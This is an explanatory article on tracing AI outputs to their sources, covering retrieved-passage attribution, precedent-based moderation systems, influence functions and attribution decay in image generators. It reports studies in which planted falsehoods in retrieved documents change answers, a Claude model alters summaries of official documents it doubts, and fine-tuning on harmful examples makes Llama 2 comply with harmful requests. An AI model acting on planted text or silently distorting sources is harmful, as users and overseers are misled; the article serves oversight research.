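| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
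| False sentence, then the question | 99 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 85 |
| After the model had already given its own answer | 85 | 84 | 96 | 53 | 73 |
| Told to use only the document | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Told to use its own knowledge | 8 | 6 | 12 | 71 | 51 |

The instruction had the largest effect. RAG prompts usually resemble the third row, which suggests that a hospital can change simple factual answers by changing its documents. It also means that a model may repeat errors or planted falsehoods in those documents. How well the model has learned a fact matters too. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false answer for 95 percent of obscure subjects but only 72 percent of famous ones.

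Earlier studies seemed to disagree about how often models follow a document that contradicts their training. According to Jeripity Venkata, models in a 2021 study kept their trained answer about 47 percent of the time, while those in a 2024 study followed the document about 96 percent of the time. The first study swapped names in existing passages, which left details that didn't fit the new name, and the second used fluent passages written to support the false answer. This difference could plausibly explain the results, but the two studies also tested different generations of models. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise found that models rely more on their training when a passage is less plausible. It also found that the passage still affected answers when the instructions said to ignore it.

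These experiments mostly concern harmless facts about films and dates. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models official-sounding documents that contradicted what the models had learned. A Claude Sonnet model failed to report about one in three as written. When it reasoned step by step first, only 10 percent of its responses were faithful to the document, and it often treated the source as a parody or a thought experiment. If a clinician needs a summary of a new guideline's recommendations, such doubts are useful when the model states them separately but harmful when they alter the summary.

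### Removing a passage to see what changes

An overseer could ask the model whether it used a passage. In one test reported in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a model credited the passage 98 percent of the time when the passage had affected its answer, but also 65 percent of the time when it hadn't. Training the model on examples of what its answer would have been without the passage cut the rate of false credit to between 21 and 38 percent, but also lowered the rate of correct credit to between 86 and 92 percent.

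A more direct method is to delete the passage and run the model again. The software can compare the new answer with the old one, or keep the old answer and compute how probable it has become:

effect of passage i = log p(answer | all passages) − log p(answer | all passages except i)

Suppose the assistant retrieved a guideline, a case report and a leaflet about sunscreen before answering "1 centimeter". With invented probabilities, the test might give this:

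| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "1 centimeter" |
|---|---|
| All three | 93% |
| Without the guideline | 40% |
| Without the case report | 83% |
| Without the leaflet | 93% |
| None | 20% |

The guideline's effect is log(0.93/0.40), or 0.84. The case report's is 0.11 and the leaflet's is zero. If the model had cited the leaflet, the dermatologist would now know that the citation was unfaithful.

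This takes one run per passage, which becomes expensive when someone wants to test every sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random subsets instead and fit a simple formula to the results. For the three passages it would be

log[p / (1 − p)] = −1.4 + 3.0 · guideline + 1.0 · report + 0 · leaflet

where each name stands for 1 if the passage is in the prompt and 0 if it is not. The weights serve as the attribution scores. The fitting method, called LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, which works because usually only a few sentences affect a given statement. In one example, ContextCite needed 32 random subsets to score 98 sentences. On three kinds of task and two small models, it matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and single removals.

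Each of these runs only computes the probability of an existing answer, and the model's weights stay the same. To remove a training example in the same way, a developer would have to retrain the model without it. Researchers are reducing the computation further. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) estimates the scores from attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are enough to approximate the effect of each individual removal with a guarantee.

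ContextCite can also trace a wrong answer to a guideline that the model misread, by testing the effect of removing the guideline. A search for supporting text would find nothing, because the guideline doesn't support the answer.

Removing sources to measure their effect gives misleading results when the sources overlap. Suppose the guideline and the case report both state the 1-centimeter margin, and the probability stays at 93 percent with either one but falls to 20 percent without both. Each source appears to have no effect if it is the only one removed. ContextCite uses random subsets of the sources, which often leave out both, so it would give each a weight of about 2.0. But a sum of separate weights cannot represent "either one is enough", and the formula would predict 40 percent instead of 20 with both removed.

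The model's training can overlap with the passages in the same way. If the assistant would answer "1 centimeter" without any documents, removing the guideline hardly changes that answer's probability, whether or not the model used the guideline. Abbas and colleagues measured how well various scores distinguish answers that came from training and answers that came from the passages, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact token for the disputed year scored 0.78. Even this comparison mostly detects what the model already knew, and Abbas and colleagues consider it too inaccurate to act on. A low removal score shows that the answer didn't need the passage, which the hospital must know before it replaces a guideline, but the model may still have used the passage.

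*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that no one can tell from a model's inputs and outputs alone whether a citation is faithful, and looks for the internal components that drive citing.

### Moderation by precedent

In content moderation, the retrieved documents are earlier cases with verdicts, and the platform wants to change its decisions by editing those cases. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system from Meta, which judges whether a user's prompt is safe. It fetches the two closest safe examples and the two closest unsafe ones, and gives them to a version of Llama 3 8B trained for this task, which outputs a verdict.

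Class-RAG performed badly on an unfamiliar set of prompts when it used its original library of 7,050 examples. It scored 0.229 on a measure that equals 1 when a classifier ranks every unsafe prompt above every safe one. Adding 1,691 examples, some from the same source as the test prompts, raised the score to 0.791 without retraining. Meta says such an update can take effect within minutes to hours, while retraining usually takes days to weeks.

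Another experiment tested whether the model follows its examples. The researchers reversed every label in the library and removed the written explanations. The verdict changed for 99.5 percent of the safe prompts but only 12.3 percent of the unsafe ones, a difference they attribute to Llama 3's safety training. Reversing every label is much cruder than a real policy change, but the result suggests that a moderator can easily ban something by editing the library but may fail to permit something the model learned to reject. During training, the model also cited the examples behind each verdict. In use, it outputs only the verdict to save time, so an overseer sees which examples it received but not which ones influenced the verdict.

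*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, built at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), that removes the language model from the final decision. A model called NoteCap first extracts the main claim, the topic and the most suspicious phrases from a post. The software embeds this summary and fetches the 16 closest precedents. Each precedent counts as a vote for its label only if the new post meets that precedent's own similarity threshold. The post gets the label with the most votes, and if no precedent qualifies, a person decides. An overseer can recompute the result because it is a kNN vote with added thresholds.

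Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators sorted into four levels of risk. They used 40,000 of the posts as precedents, 5,000 to set the similarity thresholds and 5,000 to test the system. A policy revision with new exemptions then changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. The table shows precision (the share of posts given a label that deserve it) and recall (the share of posts deserving a label that receive it), averaged over the four levels, in percent:

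| System | Precision / recall, original policy | Precision / recall, revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |

CaseLaw lost less than two points, while the other two lost between 11 and 14. The company tested its own system on its own data, but the direction of the result fits the label-reversal experiment, since a vote has no trained verdicts that could override the new labels. For the update, moderators still had to relabel about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases in the library, if the changes were spread evenly.

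An overseer of CaseLaw also has to examine more than the vote. Each precedent has a written rationale that auditors can read, but the rationale does not affect the vote. NoteCap selects the phrases that are compared. When the researchers used general-purpose language models for that step, the five closest precedents changed between repeated runs for 8 to 23 percent of posts. With NoteCap they never changed, so the company can reproduce its decisions. But if a new exemption depends on a detail that NoteCap leaves out, relabeling the precedents will not help the software distinguish exempt posts from others.

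## Can an ordinary network's output be traced to its training data?

CaseLaw's moderators can relabel a precedent because the software stores it. An ordinary classifier keeps only its weights. Leave-one-out retraining measures a training example's effect by training the network again without it, so checking 100,000 photographs would take 100,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the result of such a run from the finished network. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s for small models, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to neural networks.

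### From an example's weight to an output

Training searches for weights θ that minimize the average loss over n examples, where the loss measures how wrong the network is on an example. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z and R(θ) the average. The derivation takes four steps:

1. At the best weights, θ*, no small change lowers the average loss, so its gradient is zero: ∇R(θ*) = 0. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases.
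2. Suppose z counts slightly more, by an amount ε. The best weights shift by Δ, and the gradient of the new total must again be zero: ∇R(θ* + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0.
3. For a small shift, the slopes change in proportion to it, so ∇R(θ* + Δ) ≈ H Δ. The Hessian H is a table of how much each slope changes when each weight moves, which describes the curvature of the average loss. In the second term the shift hardly matters, because ε is small as well. This leaves H Δ + ε ∇L(z, θ*) ≈ 0.
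4. Solving for the shift gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the weights into the distance they move. The same push moves the weights only a little where the loss curves steeply, because the other examples hold them in place, and much farther where the loss is nearly flat.

Each example makes up 1/n of the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting shift by the gradient of the loss on a test example t gives the estimate:

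change in loss on t ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(t, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The raised T means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the result is positive, z helped with t, because the loss on t would be higher without z. The derivation requires the average loss to have a single lowest point and training to reach it. Regularized logistic regression meets both conditions, but neural networks usually meet neither.

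### The formula on four numbers

Suppose a model is a single number, θ, fitted to the values 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on a value z is ½(z − θ)², so the best θ is the mean, 4. At that point the gradient for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The Hessian is 1, because the gradient rises by 1 when θ rises by 1. The formula therefore predicts that removing 10 will shift θ by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. The true new value is 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

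The estimate falls short because removing 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, and the formula still uses the old curvature. The exact shift is −6/3, but the formula gives −6/4. With 1,000 values, the divisors would be 999 and 1,000, so the difference would hardly matter.

Converting the shift into a change in loss adds a further error. For a test value of 1, the loss is 4.5 at θ = 4 and 0.5 at θ = 2, so removing 10 lowers it by 4. The slope of the test loss at θ = 4 is 3, which gives an estimated fall of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. For a test value of 3, the loss is 0.5 both before and after, because 4 and 2 are equally far from 3. But the slope at θ = 4 is 1, so the estimated fall is 1.5. That would take the loss to −1, which is impossible for a squared error.

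### Influential examples need not look alike

Koh and Liang trained two classifiers on 1,800 photographs to tell dogs from fish. The first was a support vector machine that compared raw pixels, and the training photographs that influenced it most were those closest to the test photograph. The second was a pretrained network, Inception v3, with a newly trained last layer. Some of the training photographs that most helped it recognize a particular fish were of dogs.

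The formula explains how this can happen. Examples that the network gets wrong have large gradients, so they affect its parameters more. The inverse Hessian also amplifies parameter changes that would raise the loss on few other examples. A list of photographs could therefore be correct even if they look nothing like the mole.

Influence estimates can also reveal the cause of an error when the model's weights do not. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to the hospital. They left only four children in the training data, three of whom had returned, and the model then made wrong predictions for many other children. The weight for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. But when they computed influences for one of the wrong predictions, each of the four children had 30 to 40 times the influence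 of the next most influential patient. An overseer needs this kind of information to correct a system, though here it comes from a model that meets the formula's conditions.

### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian of a network with 7 billion weights would have 49 billion billion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it. For each test example, they approximate H⁻¹∇L(t, θ*) once, through many small calculations, and then multiply the result by each training example's gradient. This still takes a lot of computation for a large language model, because each gradient has billions of entries.

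EK-FAC approximates each layer's curvature separately, using two small tables and a correction for scale. One table describes the numbers entering the layer, and the other describes the error signals that training sends back to it. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature table would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two small tables have 34 million between them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC to look for influence patterns in models with up to 52 billion parameters.

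*TRAK* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that shortens the gradients instead. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, producing a much shorter list of numbers that roughly preserves how strongly any two gradients overlap. TRAK also replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights, and averages the scores over several networks, such as 20 or 100, trained separately on the same task. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyzes these steps mathematically and finds that the linear approximation causes substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Shortening the gradients too much can destroy that separation. Its main proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples.

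Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to running such methods on large models. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several of them on a 110-billion-parameter model using four processors. However, their speed test scored only 512 training sequences of 512 tokens each, a tiny fraction of what such a model trains on.

### Following the training run

EK-FAC and TRAK start from the finished network. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead calculate how a small change in an example's weight would have carried through every step of training. If one photograph had counted slightly less, each step that used it would have ended in a slightly different place, and all later steps would have started from there. For plain gradient descent, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the accumulated difference r as

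rₜ₊₁ = (I − η Hₜ) rₜ + (η/B) ∇L(z, θₜ), with the last term only if step t uses z

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and B is the number of examples in a step. I is the identity matrix, which leaves r unchanged, and Hₜ is the curvature for that step's examples. The first part carries the earlier difference forward, and the curvature changes it. The second part adds a new difference whenever the photograph appears.

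Suppose training on the four numbers starts at θ = 0 and each step covers half the remaining distance to 4. After two steps θ is 3, and the calculation predicts that removing 10 would have lowered it by 1.625. With more steps the prediction approaches 1.5, the value the influence function gives. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that influence functions approximate this calculation for long training runs even when the loss has many low points. This helps explain why the formula can work on networks that don't meet its original conditions.

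MAGIC works backward through the training run to compute the effect of every training example on one output in a single pass. It needs the network's weights at every step, but storing them all would take too much space. As *GUILD* (2026) describes, the software saves occasional checkpoints and repeats the steps between them to recover the other weights. Each new output requires another pass, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to handle many outputs together.

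The method also requires smooth training, in which a small change in an example's weight has a roughly proportional effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, so *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) modifies them and applies the method to models with up to 2 billion parameters. A hospital that wanted such attributions would have to plan for them before training its classifier, and keep the data, their order and the network's random starting weights.

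### Scoring an estimate against retraining

The simplest test compares the estimate with the result of leave-one-out retraining. After several removals, researchers compute a correlation. Pearson correlation is 1 when the estimates and actual changes lie on a rising straight line, and Spearman correlation is 1 when they rank the examples in the same order. Both are near 0 when the estimates are useless. For the four numbers, the changes in loss are:

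| Value removed | Actual change, test value 1 | Estimate | Actual change, test value 3 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.50 | +2.25 | +1.50 | +0.75 |
| 2 | +2.22 | +1.50 | +0.89 | +0.50 |
| 3 | +1.06 | +0.75 | +0.39 | +0.25 |
| 10 | −4.00 | −4.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 |

The Spearman correlation is a perfect 1 for both test values, because the estimated and actual effects both rank the values 1, 2, 3, 10 from highest to lowest. Yet for the test value 3, an overseer who asked for the most influential value would get 10, whose estimated effect is twice as large as any other, even though removing it has no effect. A good correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that the overseer sees the right examples.

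In a large dataset, removing one example may change the output less than ordinary variation between training runs does. Researchers therefore often test influence estimates with the linear datamodeling score. They choose many random subsets of the training data, train a network on each, and record its loss on a test example. They then predict each loss by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between actual and predicted losses, averaged over test examples.

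Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 percent of the training data each time. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, MAGIC scored 0.96 and existing methods scored 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC could estimate both the order of the losses and their actual values.

### Are influence functions fragile?

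Koh and Liang reported a Pearson correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual influence on a small image network with 2,616 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether this held for larger networks. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, removed them one at a time and retrained briefly from the existing weights. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the Spearman correlation for the hardest test image was 0.87 with the small network, 0.51 with LeNet and 0.22 with the much deeper ResNet-50.

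The results also depended on details an overseer would have no reason to ask about, such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes the loss more bowl-shaped. In a tiny network trained on measurements of iris flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. But for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was higher without it, at 0.69 compared with 0.42. The correlation also varied with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 in the small digit network.

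On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15, but the test covered only two images, and the retraining results were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues continued training for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph among 1.2 million. The low correlations at this scale may therefore be due as much to problems with the test as to errors in the estimates.

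Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between the estimates and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining from random weights can end at a different low point, while the formula describes a shift from the existing one.
- Engineers add a small constant to the Hessian so that its inverse exists, which has the same effect as a penalty for moving the weights far.
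- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point. Further training then improves the network on other examples too, and retraining mixes this with the effect of the removal.
- The formula extends a straight line.
- The software only approximates the inverse.

The last two are errors in the calculation, and for most networks they were at least ten times smaller than the others. Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula gives an accurate answer to a different question. That question asks for the weights θ that minimize

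mismatch with the current predictions − ε · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · (distance from the current weights)²

In words, it looks for a nearby network that does worse on one photograph while changing its predictions on the training data as little as possible. Bae and colleagues call its answer the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. They compared influence estimates on MNIST with three ways of measuring the effect of a removal, and found these Pearson correlations:

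| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the current weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The experiments removed only 20 randomly chosen examples per network, so correlations of about 0.4 in the first two columns could be chance. Most random examples also have little effect, which makes this test harder than one using the 40 highest estimates. The result in the last column is clear despite these limits. Later work, including the 2023 study of large language models, has adopted the PBRF as the target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a remedy for the original formula's poor performance.

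Whether the PBRF is a remedy depends on what the overseer wants to know. Bae and colleagues show that it can help find mislabeled examples, and it doesn't attribute the effects of longer training to a photograph. But a patient who asks whether the diagnosis would have been different without a certain photograph is asking about retraining, and the first column shows that the estimates can't be used to answer that question.

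### Harmful examples in a language model

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 230 harmless examples and 20 in which a model complied with harmful requests. This raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0.24 to 90.48 percent. They then looked for the training example with the most influence on each harmful answer and checked whether it was one of the 20.

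Three influence methods picked a harmful training example 0.1, 0.3 and 7.3 percent of the time, all below the 8 percent expected from picking at random. In one case, a method attributed instructions for insider trading to an example about recycling paper. Searching for the closest example in the model's own embedding picked a harmful one 97.7 percent of the time, although only about half of its top 20 examples were harmful.

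Part of this contrast comes from the test. Li and colleagues assumed that the harmful examples were the most influential, without removing individual ones to check. The assumption is reasonable for the harmful examples as a group, since fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left the model safe. But it also favors searching for similar text, because harmful requests resemble one another. The influence methods were approximations that took little compute, and they did not include EK-FAC. Still, scores well below chance suggest that two of the methods systematically ranked certain harmless examples above harmful ones. Li and colleagues also raise a more fundamental objection, that a large change in a model's weights need not cause a large change in its behavior.

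Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the calculation. They train a model slightly toward a sentence it has written and, separately, slightly away from it. The training passages whose loss differs most between the two versions count as influential. To test this, they trained the original model for one more step on the ten highest-ranked passages and measured how much the sentence's probability changed. For models similar to GPT-2, the average changes were, in percent:

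| Method of choosing passages | Wikipedia model | Model trained on novels and other books |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.8 | 50.0 |
| TrackStar, a gradient method | 8.9 | 56.2 |
| BM25, a search for shared words | 57.0 | 103.0 |
| Reversed calculation | 77.7 | 355.1 |

The researchers ran TrackStar without one of its curvature corrections, which may have weakened it. They also retrained the book model without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages for four generated sentences. The loss on those sentences rose most when they removed the passages chosen by the reversed calculation. Four sentences is a small sample, but retraining shows the effect of removing passages, which similarity to the output cannot show. A simple search for shared words did surprisingly well on factual text.

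### Two runs on the same data

Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data can produce different classifiers. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore argue that attribution should describe the range of networks that training could produce. Suppose, for illustration, that the mole gets malignancy scores between 55 and 65 percent across ten runs. With one photograph removed from the training data, the scores range from 30 to 90 percent, but the average is still 60. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case when fitting curves to a small artificial dataset. Removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing its neighbor barely changed the average but sharply increased the spread. A method that estimates only the change in the average would miss the neighbor's effect.

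Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix all the random choices. MAGIC then predicts how this particular network would have turned out if the same run had left out certain examples. This is closer to the dermatologist's question about the classifier in use. Fixing the choices also makes scores of 0.96 possible, because no random variation is left to make the predictions wrong. However, a photograph might matter in this run and not in the next, so the result is weaker evidence about how the training data generally affect a network.

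Most outside auditors receive only the finished model, so they can't follow its training run. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing how the model responds to further training instead. Methods that use only gradients sometimes predicted this response well, but they became less accurate as the further training got longer. Influence functions were more stable but less accurate.

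### How errors build up along a run

Access to the run does not guarantee accurate estimates either. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that existing methods usually describe plain gradient descent, even though developers train most modern models with AdamW. AdamW adjusts the step for each weight according to its recent gradients, so the calculation follows a run that never took place. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both with what happened when they left an example out of one training step and repeated the rest of the run. The Spearman correlations were:

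| Model | Learning rate | Calculation for plain gradient descent | Calculation for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimizer helped in every case, but the learning rate mattered just as much. Each training step adds a small error from the linear approximation, and larger steps add larger errors. These errors accumulate until training ends, so estimates are worst for examples seen early in a long run. The correlations are well below MAGIC's, but the tasks differ. Ilyas and Engstrom made training smooth and removed hundreds of examples at once, while Deng and colleagues removed single examples from ordinary runs.

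They also derived a formula that estimates the size of the error on each example without retraining. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors in the predicted weights. A developer could use the formula to mark unreliable attributions before showing them to an overseer, which partly addresses the worry that explanations are sometimes wrong without any sign of it.

### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

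In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), Pedro Domingos makes the much stronger claim that a network trained by gradient descent with very small steps can be written as a kernel machine. A kernel machine compares a new input x with every training example xᵢ and computes Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b, where K measures similarity and aᵢ is the example's weight. If K depends on distance, the closest examples are responsible for the output, as *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains, and the model resembles a weighted kNN vote. In Domingos's proof, b is the network's output before training, and K adds up, over the whole run, how much a change in the weights that affects the output for xᵢ also affects the output for x. The result correctly describes how each example moved the output, but it helps an overseer much less than the name suggests. In an ordinary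 kernel machine, aᵢ is the same for every input. Here it is an average weighted by the similarity between xᵢ and x during training, so it changes with each new mole. The similarity also depends on every intermediate version of the network, and people can't inspect it the way they can compare two photographs. Deleting one term doesn't show what the output would be without that example, because training without it would have changed the other terms too. The theorem therefore doesn't show that networks decide by looking up similar cases.

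### Different methods, different examples

An overseer who receives a list of influential documents may not know how much the list depends on the method that produced it. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned language models. The methods used four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal activity, embeddings from a separate model, and shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information produced rankings that agreed moderately. Agreement between methods that used different kinds was low, and it varied with the task but not much with the model.

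Schoenegger and Roth suggest that each kind of method captures a different notion of influence and that a full account may need several. Some of the methods may also be wrong. They did not retrain any models without the selected documents, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. In a dispute over a decision, a vendor and an applicant could use different published methods and present lists with few documents in common.

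### Deleting influential examples or rewriting them

The formula predicts the effect of giving an example more or less weight, so an engineer should be able to strengthen or weaken a behavior by reweighting the highest-scoring examples. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The behavior was declining to answer questions with no known answer. They used EK-FAC and 300 sample questions to find the fine-tuning examples predicted to encourage or discourage it most. One example predicted to encourage it paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a reply that declined.

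The experiments changed 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning data at a time and retrained each model, keeping the order of the examples fixed. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

The researchers then kept the selected questions but rewrote the replies. When the new replies declined to answer, the models declined more often, and when they gave an answer, the models declined less often. Rewriting replies that declined would probably have some effect whichever examples the researchers chose, but the effect was smaller when they chose examples at random. The influence scores therefore identified examples where a correction works well, even though they failed to predict the effect of deleting them. A developer can use such scores to decide which examples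 to rewrite, but should not tell an affected person that the model would have behaved differently without those examples unless someone has retrained it and checked.

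## Does any single example remain responsible when training sets are large?

When Luo and colleagues deleted the fine-tuning examples with the highest influence scores, the retrained models hardly changed. The scores may have been wrong. It may also be that the deleted examples shaped the original models, but the remaining examples taught the retrained models much the same thing. In that case, even a perfect estimate would show that most single examples make almost no difference.

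In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) removed images from the training data of image generators and measured, rather than estimated, how much the generated images changed. They conclude that, with enough training data, a generated image often can't be attributed to any single training image, person or artist.

### Switching off parts of a model to remove an image

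A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture appears. Normally one network predicts what to remove at every step. Dai and Gifford instead averaged the predictions of an ensemble of networks, each trained separately on only part of the data. They could then remove a photograph's influence by switching off every network that had trained on it.

This works only if switching off those networks doesn't remove other photographs as well. Suppose there are six photographs and four networks, and each photograph goes to a different pair of networks:

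| Photograph | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | | |
| B | yes | | yes | |
| C | yes | | | yes |
| D | | yes | yes | |
| E | | yes | | yes |
| F | | | yes | yes |

To remove A, an engineer switches off networks 1 and 2. Networks 3 and 4 never trained on A, and between them they trained on all five other photographs. The same holds for any other photograph, because no two photographs share the same pair of networks.

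The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of networks. Assigning 11 of 22 networks to each photograph allows 705,432 combinations, so 22 training runs can replace hundreds of thousands. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used 22 networks in most of its ensembles.

After each removal, the remaining networks generate the image again from the same random noise and the same prompt, if there is one. Dai and Gifford summarize the results with the counterfactual radius:

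radius(y) = the largest distance between y and y₋ᵢ, over all units i

Here y is the original image and y₋ᵢ is the version generated without unit i. A unit can be one training image, all images of one person, or all works by one artist. If the radius is small, removing any single unit changes the image little.

The removal is exact, but switching off half the networks changes the average prediction even if the removed photograph had no effect. This probably makes the radius too large, which works against the conclusion that single images matter little.

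### Influence shrinks as the training set grows

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven collections, including handwritten digits, celebrity faces and paintings. The unit was a single image in 16 ensembles, a person in six and an artist in two. The average radius fell as the number of training images n rose, roughly following an inverse power law:

average radius ≈ c / nᵃ

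The constants c and a come from fitting the data. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in training data divides the radius by the same factor. Dai and Gifford call this decline "attribution decay."

The formula accounted for 85% of the variation in pixel distance (R² = 0.85) and 59% of the variation in semantic distance (R² = 0.59), measured with embeddings from a network called OpenCLIP. A good deal of the variation in what the pictures show therefore depends on something other than training set size, perhaps the kind of picture.

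The decline might have been specific to ensembles, so Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch. For a set of 256 digits and another of 1,024, they trained one model on the full set and then one for each image, with that image left out. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. This is the most direct evidence in the study, but it covers only very small training sets. For larger ones, the result depends on the ensembles behaving like ordinary models.

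The 2024 version contains another comparison, with training sets of 384 images. For each generated image, the researchers listed the eight training images that looked most like it and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists shared at least one image for 272 of 1,024 generated images when the researchers removed training images by switching off networks, and for 283 when they retrained instead. Chance would give about 159. The two removal methods gave similar results by this measure, but with both, the closest-looking images were usually not the ones whose removal had the most effect.

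Another possible explanation is that one image is a smaller share of a larger set. To test this, Dai and Gifford divided the digits at random into 96 groups and removed one group at a time. A group contained about three images when the training set had 256, and about 85 when it had 8,192. The radius still fell as the training set grew. It also fell in models that generate faces from text prompts, and in ensembles that processed every image the same number of times.

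Commercial image generators may train on about a billion images. The 2024 version extrapolates the trend to 100 million images and predicts changes too small to see. This prediction is only a rough guide, because 100 million is about 600 times the size of the largest training set in the study.

### Fourteen digits that no removal changed

The clearest case would be an image with a radius of exactly zero. This practically never happens when pixels can take any value, because removing even an irrelevant unit shifts the pixels slightly. Dai and Gifford therefore trained an ensemble on digits whose pixels were either black or white. Of the 3,731 images it generated, 14 stayed exactly the same whichever unit they removed.

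According to the 2024 version, the training images in this experiment were removed in 190 random groups of about 316 each. The 14 digits therefore stayed the same when any one group was removed, which is a stronger result than staying the same when any one image is removed. However, each network had trained on only about a tenth of the data, so removing a group switched off about two of the 20 networks instead of half, which made it easier for an image to stay the same.

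Fourteen out of 3,731 is less than 0.4 percent, so the word "often" in the study's title is accurate only if very small changes count as no change. That is reasonable for a portrait, where nobody would notice a slightly different shade in the background, but it would be less reasonable for the dermatologist's classifier, where a tiny change in a close score can turn "benign" into "malignant".

Some outputs are exceptions to the averages. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work showing that models trained on about a billion images can still produce near copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million. An artist who finds such a copy may have good grounds to attribute it to a particular work, even though most of the model's output has no single source.

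### Looking alike is not enough

People often look for the source of a generated image by finding the most similar training image. Dai and Gifford tested this by removing the closest match from the training data and generating the image again. If the new image still resembles the removed one more than any other training image, the resemblance did not depend on the model having trained on the removed one.

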